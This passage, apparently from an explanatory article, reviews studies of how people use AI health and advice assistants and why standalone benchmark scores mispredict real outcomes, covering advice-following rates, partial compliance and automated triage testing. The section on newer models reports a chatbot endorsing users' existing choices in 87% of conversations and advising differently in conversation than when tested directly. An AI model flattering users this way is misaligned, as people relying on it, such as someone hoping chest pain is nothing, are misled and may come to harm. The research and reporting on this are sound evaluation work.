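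Two common substitutes for human participants would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues scored the same models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios than people did. They were also too consistent, with either all ten or none choosing the right course of action in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

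*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the loss of information before it reaches the assistant the "preformulation gap". Most tests, like the written cases that doctors solved with GPT-4, leave out the stage where a doctor draws out the patient's story.

### How often people follow personal advice

The Oxford participants had no illness to treat, so the trial couldn't show whether they would have acted on the advice in their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined this using people's real problems. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies.

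Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem with the model said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had received some advice about hobbies. People followed advice about serious matters almost as readily as advice about trivial ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed it.

These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how much the advice changed what people did. Luettgau and colleagues caution that participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. People may also be more selective about following advice outside a study. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed people about their ordinary use and found that 30 of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information (48%)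 had followed the advice. The sample is small, but the difference from the figures above is large.

Following the advice did not seem to help people much. Just after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no detectable difference. People who followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than people who didn't, but this gap was at least as large in the control group. The more likely explanation is that people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Comparing followers with non-followers is therefore as misleading here as it was in the hospital trials.

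The trial provides little evidence about whether people would follow dangerous advice, because the researchers made sure that nobody received any. Software checked each of the model's replies and replaced those that looked harmful. People later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the software, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these. If those 22 had followed harmful advice as often as the others followed ordinary advice, about 17 would have acted on it. They might have been more careful, but physicians in an earlier experiment trusted an AI's meaningless labels, which is some reason to doubt that.

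### Following part of a recommendation

A pension experiment gives a better measure of how advice changes people's choices, because the researchers recorded those choices before and after people saw the advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommended by AI, chosen at random, and could revise their own. Participants earned a bonus of up to 30,000 won that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

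To measure how much of the advice got through, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations. If *A* is the aggressive portfolio, *C* the conservative one and *p* the person's own, each written as a list of 11 shares, the position is

*a*(*p*) = (*A* − *C*) · (*p* − *C*) ÷ |*A* − *C*|².

This gives 0 for the conservative portfolio and 1 for the aggressive one. For example, with only two products, if the conservative portfolio had 20% in stocks and the aggressive one 60%, somebody with 30% in stocks would be at 0.25. If everyone had complied, the people who saw the aggressive portfolio would have ended 1 unit above those who saw the conservative one. The actual gap was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), so people's choices differed by about 37% as much as the advice did.

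Requiring full compliance would have overstated the risk in this case. The aggressive portfolio was 6.3 percentage points more volatile than the conservative one, but the portfolios people chose after seeing it were only 2.1 points more volatile. Expected returns rose with risk, and the expected return relative to risk did not detectably change.

Most people followed the advice only partly. Of the 400, 323 changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway. They also made many changes that the AI hadn't suggested. Overconfidence may have been one reason they held back. Afterwards, 27% said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. The overconfident participants closed about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. However,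 since the question came after the decision, some may have been justifying their choice.

Partly following an assistant's advice is usually harmless with a pension, where it produces a moderate portfolio, but it can be dangerous with medicine. Suppose an assistant recommends stopping one painkiller and starting another, and the two are unsafe together. A person who follows all or none of the advice is safe, but a person who starts the new drug without stopping the old one takes both. A standalone evaluation of the assistant would miss this harm, and so would a trial that enforced full compliance.

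### Trials with newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2024, but a trial with a stronger model suggests that a better model can still give users different advice from what it gives testers. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, told participants that they might win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice.

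When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation it suggested an amount in only 64% of the chats, and the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisors suggested. Participants rated the model as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, compared with £30.40 among people who had no advice. That difference could easily be due to chance.

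Anyone who had tested the model's answers alone and assumed people would follow them fully would have predicted donations of £97. Most of the error arose because the model gave different advice when talking to a person. It endorsed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%. Such agreement may be harmless when the subject is a donation, but it would be more worrying if someone with chest pain was hoping to hear that it was nothing.

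Newer systems might miss less of the information people have if they question them as a doctor would. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study in which physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The patients talked to the chatbot up to five days before an appointment at a Boston clinic, and its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. This is encouraging, but 98 conversations without a safety stop are consistent with a true rate of safety stops of about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and all the patients were about to see a doctor, so it can't show what they would have done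 with the chatbot's advice alone.

There is also some evidence that people can use simpler tools well. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues, who recorded what patients intended to do after using an AI symptom checker and what care they actually sought. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Symptom checkers typically ask a fixed series of questions, so people may not have to work out what to mention.

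A trial in China with nearly five times as many participants as the Oxford trial could help settle the matter. Veeva's registry entry, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes a comparison of people using the language model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with DeepSeek alone, and with doctors. The trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*.

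### What standalone evaluations are good for

A standalone evaluation can find the 20 harmful recommendations and the 100 correct warnings in the opening example, but it can't show that people followed 12 of those recommendations and ignored 40 of those warnings. Even the first two counts will be wrong if real users leave out symptoms that the testers included. Such tests are still useful because they can do several things that trials can't.

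The most obvious advantage of testing an assistant on written cases is speed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. By early March, Advisory Board (2026) was reporting the results of an independent test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions. The system recommended too little urgency in 52% of responses to emergencies. In some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. When the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. A trial would have needed months to recruit enough people in each of those situations.

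Researchers can also repeat a standalone evaluation exactly whenever a new model appears. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on the same 45 cases, ten times each. The best model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. For one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers collected 112 answers from each model in one day. Data collection for the Oxford trial took about two months, and the results appeared more than a year later.

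Automated testing has the greatest advantage over trials when the danger is rare. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 10,000, half of the people who receive it come to harm, and 1% of all users suffer the same harm for other reasons. A trial would need about 62 million people in each group to detect the difference. Testers who ran 30,000 automated conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. If they guessed which kind of question provoked it, and it appeared one time in ten when they asked such questions, 29 attempts would give them the same chance.

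Somebody still has to identify the dangerous answers. If software wrongly flagged 4% of the safe answers, people would have to check about 1,200 safe answers to find about three dangerous ones. This is feasible. Luettgau and colleagues did a similar review of flagged replies in their trial and found potential harms affecting about 1% of participants, which would have been hard to detect from average well-being.

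The results of these tests can depend heavily on how researchers ask for the answer. The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health comes from four emergency cases, each in 16 versions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the basic versions of those four cases to six other models. The models recommended too little urgency 17% of the time under the original instructions, which required them to choose one of four letters and ruled out clarifying questions. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely.

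The models hadn't necessarily become more dangerous. All of those free answers that counted as failures told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The researchers had to score this as "within 24–48 hours" because the next option on the scale was going to an emergency department immediately. Sixty percent of the free answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they needed to check or report. Whether that is safe depends on whether the patient checks, which a test with a single question and answer can't show.

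OpenAI made a related objection to the original test, that people normally ask ChatGPT Health follow-up questions and give it more context. This is fair, but the Oxford trial shows that conversation can also make things worse. John Mafi, a physician at UCLA Health quoted by Advisory Board, wanted a controlled trial before companies release such tools. A developer could use standalone evaluations to look for dangerous answers and a trial to measure how often people get those answers and act on them.

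Testers can also make their questions more realistic by reusing what people typed in earlier trials. If they gave each new model the incomplete first messages from the Oxford trial, they could quickly see whether it asked about the missing symptoms. They couldn't reuse the later messages in the same way, because people wrote those in reply to the old model.
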